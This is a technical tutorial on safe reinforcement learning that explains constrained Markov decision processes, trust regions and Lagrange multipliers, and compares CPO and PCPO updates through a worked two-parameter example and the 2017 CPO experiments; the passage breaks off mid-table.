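# Primal methods for safe reinforcement learning: CPO, PCPO, FOCOPS and P3O compared

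## The constrained problem that all four methods solve

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings and picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number called the reward. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters to increase the total reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures something the designer wants to limit, such as collisions, wear or time in a forbidden area. The agent should earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected cost below a limit.

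The four methods start from nearly the same optimisation problem but differ in how they solve it. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) introduced constrained policy optimisation (CPO) in *Constrained Policy Optimization* because they wanted every policy during training, not just the last one, to respect the limit, at least nearly. Yang and colleagues (2020) followed with PCPO, a projection-based version. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) proposed FOCOPS, which does not use second derivatives. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) introduced P3O, which replaces the constraint with a penalty.

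### Reward, cost and the limit

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, a reward function, a distribution of starting states, and transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. It also has a discount factor γ, a number just below 1 that makes a reward t steps ahead count for γᵗ of its face value. A CMDP adds a cost function C and a limit d. (There can be several costs, each with its own limit; one is enough for now.) A policy π then has two scores, its reward return and its cost return:

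J(π) = E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … ]

J_C(π) = E[ C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + … ]

where E stands for the average over the runs that π produces. A policy is feasible if J_C(π) ≤ d, and the goal is the feasible policy with the highest J. The difference c = J_C(π) − d is the constraint excess. It is negative when the current policy has room to spare.

In one of Achiam and colleagues' test tasks, for example, a simulated robot earns reward for running round a wide circle. The reward is its speed along the circle divided by one plus its distance from the circle. The robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step outside a strip that is narrower than the circle, but no wall keeps it inside. For the four-legged "ant" robot, the circle has a radius of 10, the strip reaches 3 to either side of the centre line, γ is 0.995 and the limit d is 10. Ignoring a safety margin that Achiam and colleagues add to the cost, about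 ten steps outside at the start of a run use up the limit, and an ant that spent all 500 steps of a run outside would collect a cost return of about 184. The fastest way round the circle is therefore far from feasible.

The limit applies to the average cost across runs. If nine runs in ten incur no cost and the tenth incurs a cost of 100, the average is 10, and the policy is feasible under any limit of 10 or more. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with constraints that must hold at every step, such as a torque limit on a robot arm, where exceeding the limit once can ruin the hardware. A CMDP that limits only average cost does not give this protection, even when a method solves it perfectly.

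Because the limit applies to the average cost, the best policy may also have to randomise. Suppose a shortcut earns 10 and costs 1, a detour earns 4 and costs nothing, and the limit is 0.5. Always taking the shortcut exceeds the limit. Always taking the detour meets it but earns only 4, while choosing between them by a coin flip earns 7 on average at an average cost of exactly 0.5. When there are few states and the transition probabilities are known, linear programming finds such policies directly by solving for the frequency of each state-action pair, since both returns are linear in these frequencies. This is not possible for a robot with dozens of continuous joint readings and unknown dynamics, so the methods here improve a neural network in small steps, each based on a fresh batch of runs.

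### Predicting a new policy's returns from old data

A small step requires some way of knowing, before taking it, what it will do to reward and to cost. The basic quantity for this is the advantage. Let V(s) be the return that policy π expects from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) the return if it first takes action a and then carries on as usual. The advantage is the difference:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

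An action with an advantage of 3 has an expected return 3 higher than the policy's average in that state. Advantages therefore average to zero over the policy's own actions. The cost advantage A_C is defined the same way, with costs in place of rewards, so an action with a positive A_C has a higher expected cost than the policy's average in that state.

An exact identity, which goes back to Kakade and Langford in 2002, expresses the difference between two policies' returns through these advantages:

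J(π′) − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × E[ A(s, a) ], with states and actions both from π′

Here A belongs to the old policy π, and the average over states discounts later visits using γ. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, write the advantage as the expected value of r + γV(s′) − V(s), where s′ is the next state, and add up the discounted terms along a run of π′. Each γV(s′) cancels against the −V(s) of the following step, leaving the discounted sum of the rewards that π′ collects minus the V of the starting state. The average of V over starting states is the old policy's return. The same argument gives J_C(π′) − J_C(π) in terms of cost advantages.

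If the advantages were known everywhere, it would be enough to pick a π′ with a high average reward advantage and a low average cost advantage. But these averages are taken over states from π′, and the data come from π. Suppose the robot jogs round well inside the strip under the old policy and runs faster under a candidate policy. The faster robot will drift wide in the turns and reach states near the boundary that the old policy never visited, and how often it does so depends on the candidate in a complicated way. As Zhang, Vuong and Ross point out for the cost constraint, checking it directly requires new samples after each update, and an optimiser compares many candidates before selecting one.

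The way round this is to use the wrong states. The surrogate keeps the actions of π′ but takes the states from π:

surrogate change in return = 1/(1 − γ) × E[ A(s, a) ], with states from π and actions from π′

Recorded data are now enough. The recorded actions also come from the old policy π, but weighting each one by the probability ratio π′(a|s)/π(a|s) corrects for that. If π took an action with probability 0.2 and the candidate π′ takes it with probability 0.3, each recorded instance counts 1.5 times.

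At π′ = π the surrogate has the same value and the same gradient with respect to the policy's parameters as the true return, so a small enough step that improves one improves the other. Schulman and colleagues prove that the new policy's return is at least the surrogate's estimate minus a penalty that grows with the distance between the policies. The penalty's coefficient is 4εγ/(1 − γ)², where ε is the largest advantage in absolute value. For γ = 0.99 that comes to 39,600ε. Optimising the bound directly would therefore barely change the policy, so practical methods set the permitted distance by hand.

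### Keeping the new policy close to the old one

The distance here is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions p and q, it is the average, under p, of log(p/q). It is zero when they are identical and grows as they separate. If a policy that chooses between two actions with equal probability shifts to 57:43, the divergence is just under 0.01, a common value for the largest step allowed. Strictly, the KL divergence is not a distance, because swapping p and q changes its value. The trust-region paper of 2015 measures it from old to new, while CPO and FOCOPS measure it from new to old. The direction makes little difference. In the example, the two directions give 0.0099 and 0.0098, and *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the improvement guarantee holds for either.

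A trust region is the set of policies whose KL divergence from the current one, averaged over the states in the data, is at most δ. The surrogate can be trusted, to some extent, only inside this region. The theory calls for a small divergence in every state, but that would require one constraint per state, so the trust region bounds the average instead. Schulman and colleagues found it practical to compare the two versions on only one locomotion-style task, balancing a pole on a cart. The per-state version learned somewhat more slowly there and otherwise behaved much the same.

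Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), the algorithm of that 2015 paper, maximises the reward surrogate within the trust region and ignores cost. It replaces the surrogate with a linear approximation, whose slope is the reward gradient g, and the KL divergence with a quadratic approximation, whose curvature is the Fisher matrix H. The best direction is then H⁻¹g, and TRPO steps as far in that direction as δ allows. Because both approximations can be inaccurate, a line search shortens the step until the actual surrogate improves and the actual divergence is at most δ. Without the line search, occasional large steps ruined the policy. Fixing δ also mattered, since TRPO, with δ = 0.01 throughout, learned to make a simulated hopper and walker move forward, while an older method that used the same direction but a fixed step coefficient never did.

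*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which drops the matrix H and clips the probability ratio instead. PPO computes each term of the surrogate with the original ratio and again with the ratio clipped to the interval from 1 − ε to 1 + ε (this ε is a tuning constant, typically 0.2), then keeps the smaller value. With ε = 0.2, an action with advantage +1 and ratio 1.5 contributes only 1.2, so raising its probability further gains nothing. With advantage −1 and the same ratio, the action contributes the full −1.5, so the gradient still lowers its probability. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, the unclipped surrogate averaged −0.39 and the clipped one 0.82. Clipping is softer than a trust region because it removes the incentive to move the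 ratio further but doesn't prevent it from moving. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) notes, however, that clipping approximates a trust region without the second-order computation.

### The shared update problem

TRPO with a cost constraint is the problem that the four methods have in common. Given the current policy πₖ and a batch of its runs, find the policy π that does the following:

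maximise E[ A(s, a) ]

subject to J_C(πₖ) + 1/(1 − γ) × E[ A_C(s, a) ] ≤ d

and average KL(π ‖ πₖ) ≤ δ

with states from πₖ and actions from π throughout. The factor 1/(1 − γ) has gone from the top line because it does not affect which policy is best. In the middle line it has to stay, since there the surrogate adds up with a real measured cost and the sum must come out in the units of d.

CPO poses the problem in exactly this form. FOCOPS does too, except that it first searches for the best policy of any kind, not only among those the network can represent. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on constrained policy updates, states the problem the same way when it reviews FOCOPS. PCPO splits the update into a reward step and a correction. P3O starts one step earlier, from the exact identity, which depends on the states the new policy visits. It turns the cost constraint into a penalty and only then substitutes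 the states visited by the old policy. Clipped ratios replace the last line of the problem.

For small δ the problem has a simpler version in the network's parameters. Write x for the change in parameters, and b for the gradient of the cost return, the counterpart of g. Then:

maximise gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ

The divergence has no constant or linear term because its value and slope are both zero at x = 0. The trust region is an ellipsoid around the current policy, and the boundary of the cost constraint is a hyperplane. The update must lie in the part of the ellipsoid on the side of the hyperplane that satisfies the constraint. If c is positive and large enough, the hyperplane misses the ellipsoid and no point in the ellipsoid satisfies the constraint. The update problem is then infeasible, and a method needs a fallback.

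Even an exact solution keeps only the surrogate cost below d. The new policy's true cost can exceed d by an amount that depends on δ, and noise in the batch adds further error.

### A multiplier as a price

The standard tool for a constrained problem is the Lagrange multiplier, a number ν ≥ 0 that turns the constraint into a charge:

maximise J(π) − ν (J_C(π) − d)

This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward R − νC at each step. Kushwaha and colleagues describe the multiplier as a price, which is the most useful way to think of it. At ν = 2, a step outside the strip sets the robot back as much as losing 2 points of reward, and it will leave the strip only where that pays. If the price is too low the robot overspends the limit; if it is too high the robot hardly dares to run. At the right price the best policy for the priced problem spends exactly d, or else the limit never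 mattered and the right price is zero. (The trust region gets a multiplier as well, λ, which is the price of moving away from the old policy.)

A good fixed penalty is hard to guess. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated ant on the circle task with different fixed penalties. With a penalty of 1, the ant pursued reward and incurred very high costs, while with a penalty of 5 it kept costs low but never learned to earn any reward. Any fixed penalty that works on this task would lie between 1 and 5, and nothing about the task indicates the right value in advance.

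Primal-dual methods, also called Lagrangian methods, learn the price. They alternate a policy step at the current ν with an adjustment of ν:

ν ← max(0, ν + α (J_C(π) − d))

where α is a learning rate. The price goes up while the policy overspends and down while it underspends. Primal methods make each update respect the constraint as far as the data allow, without waiting for a learned price to settle. The definition in Xu, Lang and Lan (2020), in *CRPO*, is stricter and excludes multipliers altogether, which puts CPO on the primal-dual side; the looser sense is the one in use here. What matters in practice is memory. CPO does use a multiplier, but it works out a new one from each batch, so an earlier mistake in the price does not carry over.

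A learned multiplier accumulates every past gap between the policy's cost and the limit. Suppose the limit is 10, α is 0.1, and the policy's cost stays at 14 for five updates. The multiplier rises by 0.4 each time, or 2.0 in all. When the policy's cost then falls to 10, the multiplier is at its peak and keeps pushing the cost down. The multiplier returns to its starting value only after the policy has fallen below the limit by a total of 20 across updates. By then the policy has given up reward it could have kept, and the multiplier drops too low, so the cost climbs again. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) identifies this as integral control, in which the controller responds only to accumulated error. In the paper's training curves for a simulated four-legged robot, the multiplier lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle,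 which is characteristic of a badly tuned integral controller.

Tuning α helps only to a limited extent. With a small α, the multiplier takes a long time to grow large enough to enforce the limit, and with a large α, it overcorrects. The convergence theory in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) requires a policy step size much larger than the multiplier's, so training can produce many policies that violate the limit before the multiplier catches up. Achiam and colleagues saw this lag in their own primal-dual baseline. The ant stayed near its limit until roughly iteration 350, when it learned to run and its cost rose too fast for the multiplier to keep up. On a simpler robot, they tried starting with a very high multiplier of 1,000, which kept the cost under the limit but substantially reduced the reward.

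These problems don't rule out learned multipliers. Stooke and colleagues kept a learned multiplier but damped the swings by making it also respond to the current violation and its trend. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that this method was itself sensitive to its settings, and cut violations by up to 74% with a different controller. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the instability a broadly recognised challenge, even with a single multiplier.

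### An example small enough to do by hand

The numbers that follow are an invented illustration and come from none of the papers. A policy has two parameters, and at the current policy:

H = diag(1, 4), g = (1, 2), b = (1, 1), c = −0.05, δ = 0.01

Under H, a change in the second parameter uses four times as much of the trust-region limit as an equal change in the first. Raising the second parameter increases reward twice as much as raising the first by the same amount, and increases cost equally. The current policy is feasible, with its cost 0.05 below the limit.

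TRPO looks only at g, H and δ. Its direction is H⁻¹g = (1, 0.5): the second parameter has twice the slope, but at four times the curvature it gets half the movement. The length follows from the trust region. With gᵀH⁻¹g = 1 + 1 = 2, the multiple of H⁻¹g that just reaches the edge is √(2δ/2) = √0.01 = 0.1, so the step is

x = (0.10, 0.05)

and indeed ½ (0.10² + 4 × 0.05²) = 0.01. The linearised reward gain is 1 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.20. The linearised cost rise is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15, three times the 0.05 that is allowed, and the new policy would be over its limit by 0.10.

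A crude fix is to take a third of the step, which raises cost by exactly 0.05. But this reduces the reward gain to 0.067 and uses only a ninth of the divergence that the trust region permits. The direction is also poor when cost is limited, because two thirds of the added cost comes from the first parameter, which yields only 1 unit of reward per unit of cost, while the second yields 2.

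## Constrained policy optimisation: solving for reward and cost in one step

From each batch of runs, CPO computes a single step that raises reward as much as the cost limit and trust region allow. In the running example, this step points in a different direction from TRPO's and can be found with a little algebra. Achiam and colleagues also proved a worst-case bound on how far such a step can exceed the cost limit. They could therefore describe CPO as a method with guarantees throughout training, though the guarantee is much weaker than that sounds.

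### A bound on the surrogate's error

The surrogate's error comes from averaging advantages over the old policy's states instead of the new one's. The gap between the two averages is at most the largest average advantage in any one state, multiplied by the total difference between the two policies' state frequencies. Achiam and colleagues then bound the difference in states by the difference in actions:

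total difference in state frequencies ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ) × E[ TV(π′, π) ]

TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two policies' action probabilities in a state. A shift from 50:50 to 57:43 has a TV distance of 0.07. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because one changed action can alter the whole remainder of a run. Putting the pieces together gives

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × E[ A_C(s, a) ] + 2γε_C/(1 − γ)² × E[ TV(π′, π) ]

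with states from π and actions from π′. To find ε_C, take the new policy's average cost advantage in every state, ignore the sign, and keep the largest value. The same formula with reward advantages and a minus sign before the last term is a lower bound on the change in reward return.

A trust region limits KL divergence, not TV distance, but Pinsker's inequality connects them: TV ≤ √(KL/2). (For the shift to 57:43 it is almost exact, since √(0.0098/2) is 0.07.) Inside the trust region the average TV distance is therefore at most √(δ/2). If the new policy also keeps its surrogate cost at or below d, what remains is

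J_C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε_C/(1 − γ)²

With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the last term is about 1,400 ε_C. Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 in their experiments, which makes it about 5,600 ε_C. An ant that spends a whole run outside the strip has a cost return of about 184, which is 174 above its limit, so the bound is informative only when ε_C is below about 0.03. Because ε_C is a maximum over all states, a single state can push it above that level. If the new policy tends to turn outwards in one state near the edge, and this adds half a step outside the strip on average, then ε_C is at least 0.5 and the bound permits an excess of 2,800.

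The bound gets looser as γ approaches 1, which is where these methods work best in practice. *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs* (Dai and Gluzman, 2021) rescales returns to a per-step average, so that the difference between two policies' returns approaches a finite value as γ goes to 1. The 2017 bound on that difference still goes to minus infinity. The paper replaces one factor of 1/(1 − γ) with a finite coefficient that measures how strongly a change in transition probabilities can shift the state frequencies. When the starting state soon stops affecting a run, the surrogate's error can therefore be far smaller than the 2017 bound allows. This helps explain why large discount factors work, but it gives no usable number for a robot, because the coefficient depends on the transition probabilities under the new policy.

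In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) found the same factor when they extended CPO from average cost to the probability of a costly run. Their bound also loosens as γ rises unless δ shrinks to compensate. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.995 would require a δ about sixteen times smaller. They also point out that neither their bound nor CPO's includes the error from estimating advantages and costs from a finite batch.

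Achiam and colleagues derive an update that would keep the guarantee in full, apart from this estimation error. It subtracts a multiple of √KL from the objective and adds another to the cost in the constraint. Every policy it produces satisfies the limit, provided the starting policy does, and the return never falls. But the steps are tiny. Suppose γ is 0.99, the policy is 5 below its limit and ε_C is 0.1. Even a step that leaves the surrogate cost unchanged can then have a KL divergence of at most about 0.000013, nearly 800 times smaller than the usual 0.01. CPO instead drops the error terms and uses a trust region of fixed size, so it loses the strict guarantee.

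The bound still justifies the form of the update. It depends on the average distance between the two policies, not the largest distance in any state, so limiting the average, which TRPO did for convenience, now has a theoretical basis. The worst-case excess also goes to zero as δ does. Because the bound starts from d rather than the current policy's cost, violations do not accumulate across updates, as long as each update problem has a solution.

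For reward, the corresponding result only limits the possible loss to √(2δ)γε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the reward counterpart of ε_C. Its proof relies on being allowed to leave the policy unchanged, which gives a surrogate value of zero. This is not allowed when the current policy already exceeds its cost limit, and the best permitted step may lower even the surrogate reward.

### From two prices to one step

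In practice CPO solves the linearised problem from the previous section: maximise gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ. It puts a price ν on the cost constraint and a price λ on the trust region:

gᵀx − ν (c + bᵀx) − λ (½ xᵀHx − δ)

Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives the step:

x = (1/λ) H⁻¹(g − νb)

This is TRPO's direction with g − νb in place of g. The price ν determines how far cost bends the direction, and λ determines the length. To find the two prices, substitute the step back in. With the shorthand q = gᵀH⁻¹g, r = gᵀH⁻¹b and s = bᵀH⁻¹b, what remains is the dual problem:

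minimise (q − 2νr + ν²s)/(2λ) − νc + λδ over λ > 0 and ν ≥ 0

A problem with thousands of unknowns, one for each network parameter, has become a problem with two. (With m cost constraints there are m + 1.) The vectors H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b come from the conjugate gradient method, which never inverts H. For a single constraint the dual has a closed solution. When the cost limit restricts the step,

λ = √( (q − r²/s) / (2δ − c²/s) ) and ν = (r + λc)/s

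If the formula for ν gives a negative number, the cost limit does not affect this update, so ν is zero and CPO takes the same step as TRPO. This also happens when the current policy's cost is so far below the limit that the whole trust region is safe.

In the running example, H⁻¹g = (1, 0.5) and H⁻¹b = (1, 0.25), so q = 2, r = 1.5 and s = 1.25. Then

λ = √( (2 − 1.8) / (0.02 − 0.002) ) = 10/3

ν = (1.5 − 0.05 × 10/3) / 1.25 = 16/15

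x = 0.3 × (1 − 16/15, 0.5 − 4/15) = (−0.02, 0.07)

The linearised reward gain is −0.02 + 2 × 0.07 = 0.12. The cost rises by −0.02 + 0.07 = 0.05, which is the full increase the limit allows. The divergence is ½ (0.02² + 4 × 0.07²) = 0.01, which equals δ. Cutting TRPO's step to a third also kept the cost within its limit but gained only 0.067 in reward.

The first entry is negative, even though raising the first parameter increases reward, because that parameter yields only 1 unit of reward per unit of cost, which is less than the cost constraint's Lagrange multiplier of 16/15. CPO lowers it slightly, which frees 0.02 of cost for the second parameter, where each unit of cost yields 2 units of reward. Consistent with this multiplier, raising the cost limit by 0.01 would increase the best attainable gain by about 0.0105, close to 0.01 × 16/15.

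Geometrically, the step has two parts. The first goes to the nearest point on the cost boundary, as measured by H, which is (0.04, 0.01). It uses a tenth of the permitted divergence and gains 0.06 in reward. The second uses the other nine tenths to move by (−0.06, 0.06) along the boundary, which leaves cost unchanged and gains another 0.06 in reward.

The same formulas cover a policy that is slightly over its limit. If c were +0.05 instead of −0.05, λ would still be 10/3, but ν would rise to 4/3 and the step would be (−0.10, 0.05). This step removes the entire excess and leaves the linearised reward unchanged. ν therefore adjusts to a violation in the next update.

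The dual printed in the CPO paper ends in λδ/2, but the trust region in the main text, ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ, gives λδ. The difference arises because the theorem in the supplement uses xᵀHx ≤ δ, without the ½. Achiam's doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), reprints CPO and keeps the printed form. Two open-source safe reinforcement learning libraries, FSRL and OmniSafe (2023), replace δ in the supplement's solution with 2δ, which agrees with the formulas above. An implementation that follows the printed version is safe but takes smaller steps than the trust region allows. In the example, it gives λ = 5, ν = 1 and a step of (0, 0.05), which uses half the permitted divergence and gains 0.10 instead of 0.12.

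### Checking the step before taking it

Like TRPO, CPO uses a line search to shorten the proposed step x where necessary. CPO's search also requires the surrogate cost to pass a test.

In OmniSafe's code, a step must pass three tests. The divergence must be at most δ. The surrogate cost may rise by no more than the gap between the current cost and the limit, or not at all if the policy is already over the limit. The surrogate reward must not fall unless the policy starts over the limit, since a loss of reward may then be unavoidable. After each failed attempt, the code multiplies the step by 0.8. After 20 failures, it leaves the policy unchanged.

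When a policy starts below its cost limit, a shortened step gains less reward but is still safe in the linear approximation. Shortening matters more when the policy starts above its limit, because the full step would only just reach the boundary, so half the step leaves half the excess cost in place. The line search still accepts the shorter step because, above the limit, it only requires that cost doesn't rise.

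Implementations also differ in ways that change the algorithm. FSRL rescales the proposed step to length 1 before the line search, which the CPO paper does not do. The two Lagrange multipliers then determine only the step's direction, and the line search has to set its length.

The line search reuses the batch that produced the proposed update, so it can detect linearisation error but not sampling error or the cost of states that only the new policy will visit. Sampling error alone can be considerable. For the ant, each batch held 100,000 steps, or 200 full-length runs. If the cost per run had a standard deviation of 20 (a hypothetical figure), the estimate of J_C would have a standard error of 1.4, against a limit of 10. A policy could then exceed its limit by 1.4 while the estimated c is zero.

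### When no permitted step satisfies the limit

Errors like these can push a policy so far over its limit that no step inside the trust region brings it back. The largest reduction in cost that the trust region permits is √(2δs). If c is above that value, the update problem is infeasible and the formula for λ has a negative number under its square root. In the running example, the threshold is √(0.02 × 1.25), or about 0.158.

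Beyond the threshold, CPO drops reward from the problem and lowers cost as fast as the trust region allows:

x = −√(2δ/s) H⁻¹b

In the example, this step is about (−0.126, −0.032), which lowers the linearised cost by 0.158 and the linearised reward by 0.19. A policy 0.30 over its limit would need one such step. If the gradients stayed the same, the policy would then be 0.142 over, and the next ordinary update could remove the rest.

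This recovery step continues smoothly from the ordinary one. As c approaches the threshold from below, the safe part of the trust region shrinks to a single point, both Lagrange multipliers grow without limit, and the direction H⁻¹(g − νb) turns towards −H⁻¹b. Achiam and colleagues give this continuity as their reason for choosing the recovery step. The step then goes through the line search, like any other proposed step.

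The rule has two weaknesses. Recovery steps don't use the gradient g, so a policy far over its limit can lose much of what it has learned about the task. PCPO, the subject of the next section, handles infeasibility by projection and has no separate recovery mode. The rule also covers only one constraint, which was all that Achiam and colleagues' experiments needed. With several constraints, lowering one cost can raise another, so the constraints have to be ranked. Tangri and Calliess ranked their two, one on average cost and one on a bound for the probability of a costly run (the tail bound). If no permitted step brings the average within its limit, their method lowers the average. If the average can be brought within its limit but the tail bound cannot, the method lowers the tail bound as far as possible while keeping the average within its limit. It optimises reward only when both constraints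 can be met.

### A safety margin from predicted risk

Since the surrogate, the linearisation and the sampling all introduce errors, Achiam and colleagues built in a margin. They replace the cost C with a larger one:

C⁺ = C + αΔ

Here Δ is the estimated probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next T steps, and α is a weight (unrelated to the multiplier's learning rate). A neural network with one hidden layer of 32 units estimates Δ and is updated after each batch. T was 5 for the point mass and 20 for the ant and the humanoid. Since Δ is never negative, the return of C⁺ is at least as large as that of C, so a policy that keeps the shaped cost below d also keeps the true cost below d.

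Shaping also signals danger to the agent earlier. An ant running at the edge of the strip incurs no cost under C until it crosses, but C⁺ imposes a cost while the ant can still turn, and that cost rises with the predicted risk. This gives the algorithm a gradient to follow in states where the true cost is zero.

The margin depends on the network's predictions and can be large. With α = 1, an ant that never leaves the strip but has a predicted risk of 5% at every step accumulates a shaped cost return of about 9.2 over 500 steps, close to the limit of 10. Achiam and colleagues set α to 1 in most tasks and to 0.01 in one whose limit was 0.2. With α = 1 in that task, the same predicted risk would have produced a shaped cost return about 46 times the limit.

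### The 2017 experiments

Achiam and colleagues trained three simulated agents: a point mass with 2 action dimensions, a four-legged ant with 8 and a simple humanoid with 10. All three ran the circle task. The point mass and the ant also ran a gathering task, in which an agent earns a reward of 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb. Each run starts with two apples and eight bombs for the point mass, and eight of each for the ant. The ant also loses 10 points of reward if it falls over. Every policy network had hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and all experiments used δ = 0.01.

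| Task | Cost limit d | Steps per run | Steps per batch | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | 5 | 50–65 | 50,000 | 5 |
| Ant-Circle | 10 | 500 | 100,000 | 10 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 10 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 10 |
| Point-Gather | 0.1 | 15 | 50,000 | 5 |
| Ant-Gather | 0.2 | 500 | 100,000 | 10 |

TRPO, trained on reward alone, exceeded the cost limit in all five tasks, so none of the limits was trivial. CPO brought the cost close to the limit in every task and kept it there. In Point-Circle and Point-Gather, it followed the limit almost exactly. The amount of data may have helped, since a batch in Point-Gather held more than 3,000 runs, while a batch for the humanoid held about 50.

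Most of these curves show the shaped cost C⁺, because that is what CPO constrained. Only Point-Gather, with its short runs, had no shaping, so it is the only task where the main comparison shows the true cost. In the other four tasks, when the shaped cost is at the limit, the true cost is below it. This is good for safety, but it makes the close match between curve and limit weaker evidence than it seems of how well CPO controls the true cost. The agent may also have given up some reward to keep this margin.

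The main baseline was primal-dual optimisation (PDO), which learns its multiplier. Achiam and colleagues gave it the same trust-region step, line search, shaped costs and settings as CPO, so that the two differed only in how they obtained ν. They tried learning rates of 0.001 and 0.01 for the multiplier and reported results for 0.01, which worked better. PDO usually ended up within the limit, but its cost went above and below the limit during training.

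In the 2017 paper, Achiam and colleagues argued that starting the multiplier at 1,000, as they did in the two point-mass tasks, is inadequate in general, because the multiplier may have fallen too low by the time the agent discovers a new, higher-cost behaviour. They did not test the high start on the ant, where the cost had risen faster than the ordinary multiplier. Achiam is more careful in his thesis, where he writes that the high start suffices in these experiments but may not elsewhere, and that CPO's apparent advantage over learned multipliers "is complicated and merits further analysis". His later benchmark, Safety Gym, exposed limits of CPO that these five tasks had not.

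Achiam and colleagues also compared CPO with fixed penalties of 1, 5 and 50 per unit of shaped cost, using TRPO to train the penalised versions. (The penalised reward has a plus sign in the 2017 paper, corrected to a minus in the thesis.) On Ant-Circle, a penalty of 1 was too low and 5 was too high, while CPO reached the cost limit and still earned reward without a hand-chosen penalty. Kushwaha and colleagues note in their survey that adding costs to the reward with fixed weights does not guarantee that the policy meets the constraint.

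The range of usable values for the multiplier ν can be narrow, as the running example shows. With ν fixed at 1 and the step length again set by the trust region, the step is (0, 0.071), which raises cost by 0.071 and breaks the limit. With ν fixed at 1.5, the step is about (−0.126, 0.032), which lowers reward by 0.063 even though the policy had room to increase its cost. The correct ν for this update is 16/15, but it would be wrong for the next update if c or the gradients had changed. For instance, when the policy was 0.05 over the limit, the correct ν was 4/3.

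To separate the effect of shaping from that of the update, Achiam and colleagues ran CPO with and without shaping on the two ant tasks and measured the true cost. Without shaping, CPO slightly exceeded the limit, by far less than the thousands that the bound would permit. With shaping, which adds a margin based on a rough prediction of risk, the violations almost disappeared. This comparison is the paper's most direct evidence of how useful the guarantee is in practice.

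These results also depended on how the algorithm estimated cost advantages. Achiam and colleagues used generalised advantage estimation, which has a setting between 0 and 1. At 1, the estimate relies fully on the costs recorded later in the run; lower values give more weight to a cost critic, a second network trained to predict future cost. With a setting of 1, CPO greatly overestimated the size of the cost gradient b for the ant and the humanoid, and took unsafe steps.

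This can happen when CPO overestimates b, for example. If the policy in the running example is 0.05 over the limit and the estimate of b is twice its true value, CPO computes a step that should lower cost by 0.05 but lowers it by only 0.025, leaving half the violation. The line search would not catch the mistake, because it estimates the new policy's cost from the same faulty advantages. Achiam and colleagues settled on 0.5 after trying 0.5, 0.92 and 1, and found that 0.92 worked nearly as well. The point mass learned equally well with all three values.

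## Projection-based updates: improve reward first, then restore the constraint

CPO finds its step by solving for reward and cost together. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) splits the update into two smaller problems. Its method, PCPO, first takes the TRPO step, which ignores cost. If that step breaks the cost limit, PCPO then moves to the nearest policy that satisfies it. In the linearised problem, such a policy exists no matter how far the current policy exceeds the limit, as long as b is not zero, so PCPO has no separate recovery rule.

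### A reward step and a correction

The reward step is TRPO's. With q = gᵀH⁻¹g, r = gᵀH⁻¹b and s = bᵀH⁻¹b as before,

x½ = √(2δ/q) H⁻¹g

The correction then solves a second problem:

minimise ½ (x − x½)ᵀM(x − x½) subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0

The matrix M determines how the projection measures distance. With M = H, the distance is a quadratic approximation of the KL divergence between the two policies. With M = I, the identity matrix, it is half the squared Euclidean distance between their network parameters, and the projection is called the L² projection.

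To solve the problem, put a multiplier μ on the constraint and set the derivative to zero. This gives x = x½ − μM⁻¹b, and the constraint then fixes μ. The whole update is

x = √(2δ/q) H⁻¹g − max(0, (√(2δ/q) r + c) / (bᵀM⁻¹b)) M⁻¹b

The numerator inside the bracket is the predicted excess cost after the reward step, which is the excess before the step plus the cost the step adds. If it is negative, the TRPO step already meets the limit and PCPO makes no correction. Otherwise PCPO moves along −M⁻¹b, the direction that lowers cost most for the distance travelled. The denominator is the predicted fall in cost from a step equal to −M⁻¹b.

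The projection constraint printed in the paper omits the factor 1/(1 − γ) in front of the cost advantage, though the proofs include it. With γ = 0.995 the factor is 200, so code that followed the printed version would make b 200 times too small and the correction for an existing excess 200 times too large.

In the running example, the TRPO step (0.10, 0.05) puts the cost 0.10 above the limit. The KL projection corrects this along H⁻¹b = (1, 0.25). Subtracting this vector once would lower the cost by 1.25, so PCPO subtracts 0.08 times the vector. The L² projection uses b = (1, 1) instead, which would lower the cost by 2, so PCPO subtracts 0.05 times that vector.

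| Update | Step | Reward gain | Cost rise (0.05 allowed) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | (0.10, 0.05) | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.010 |
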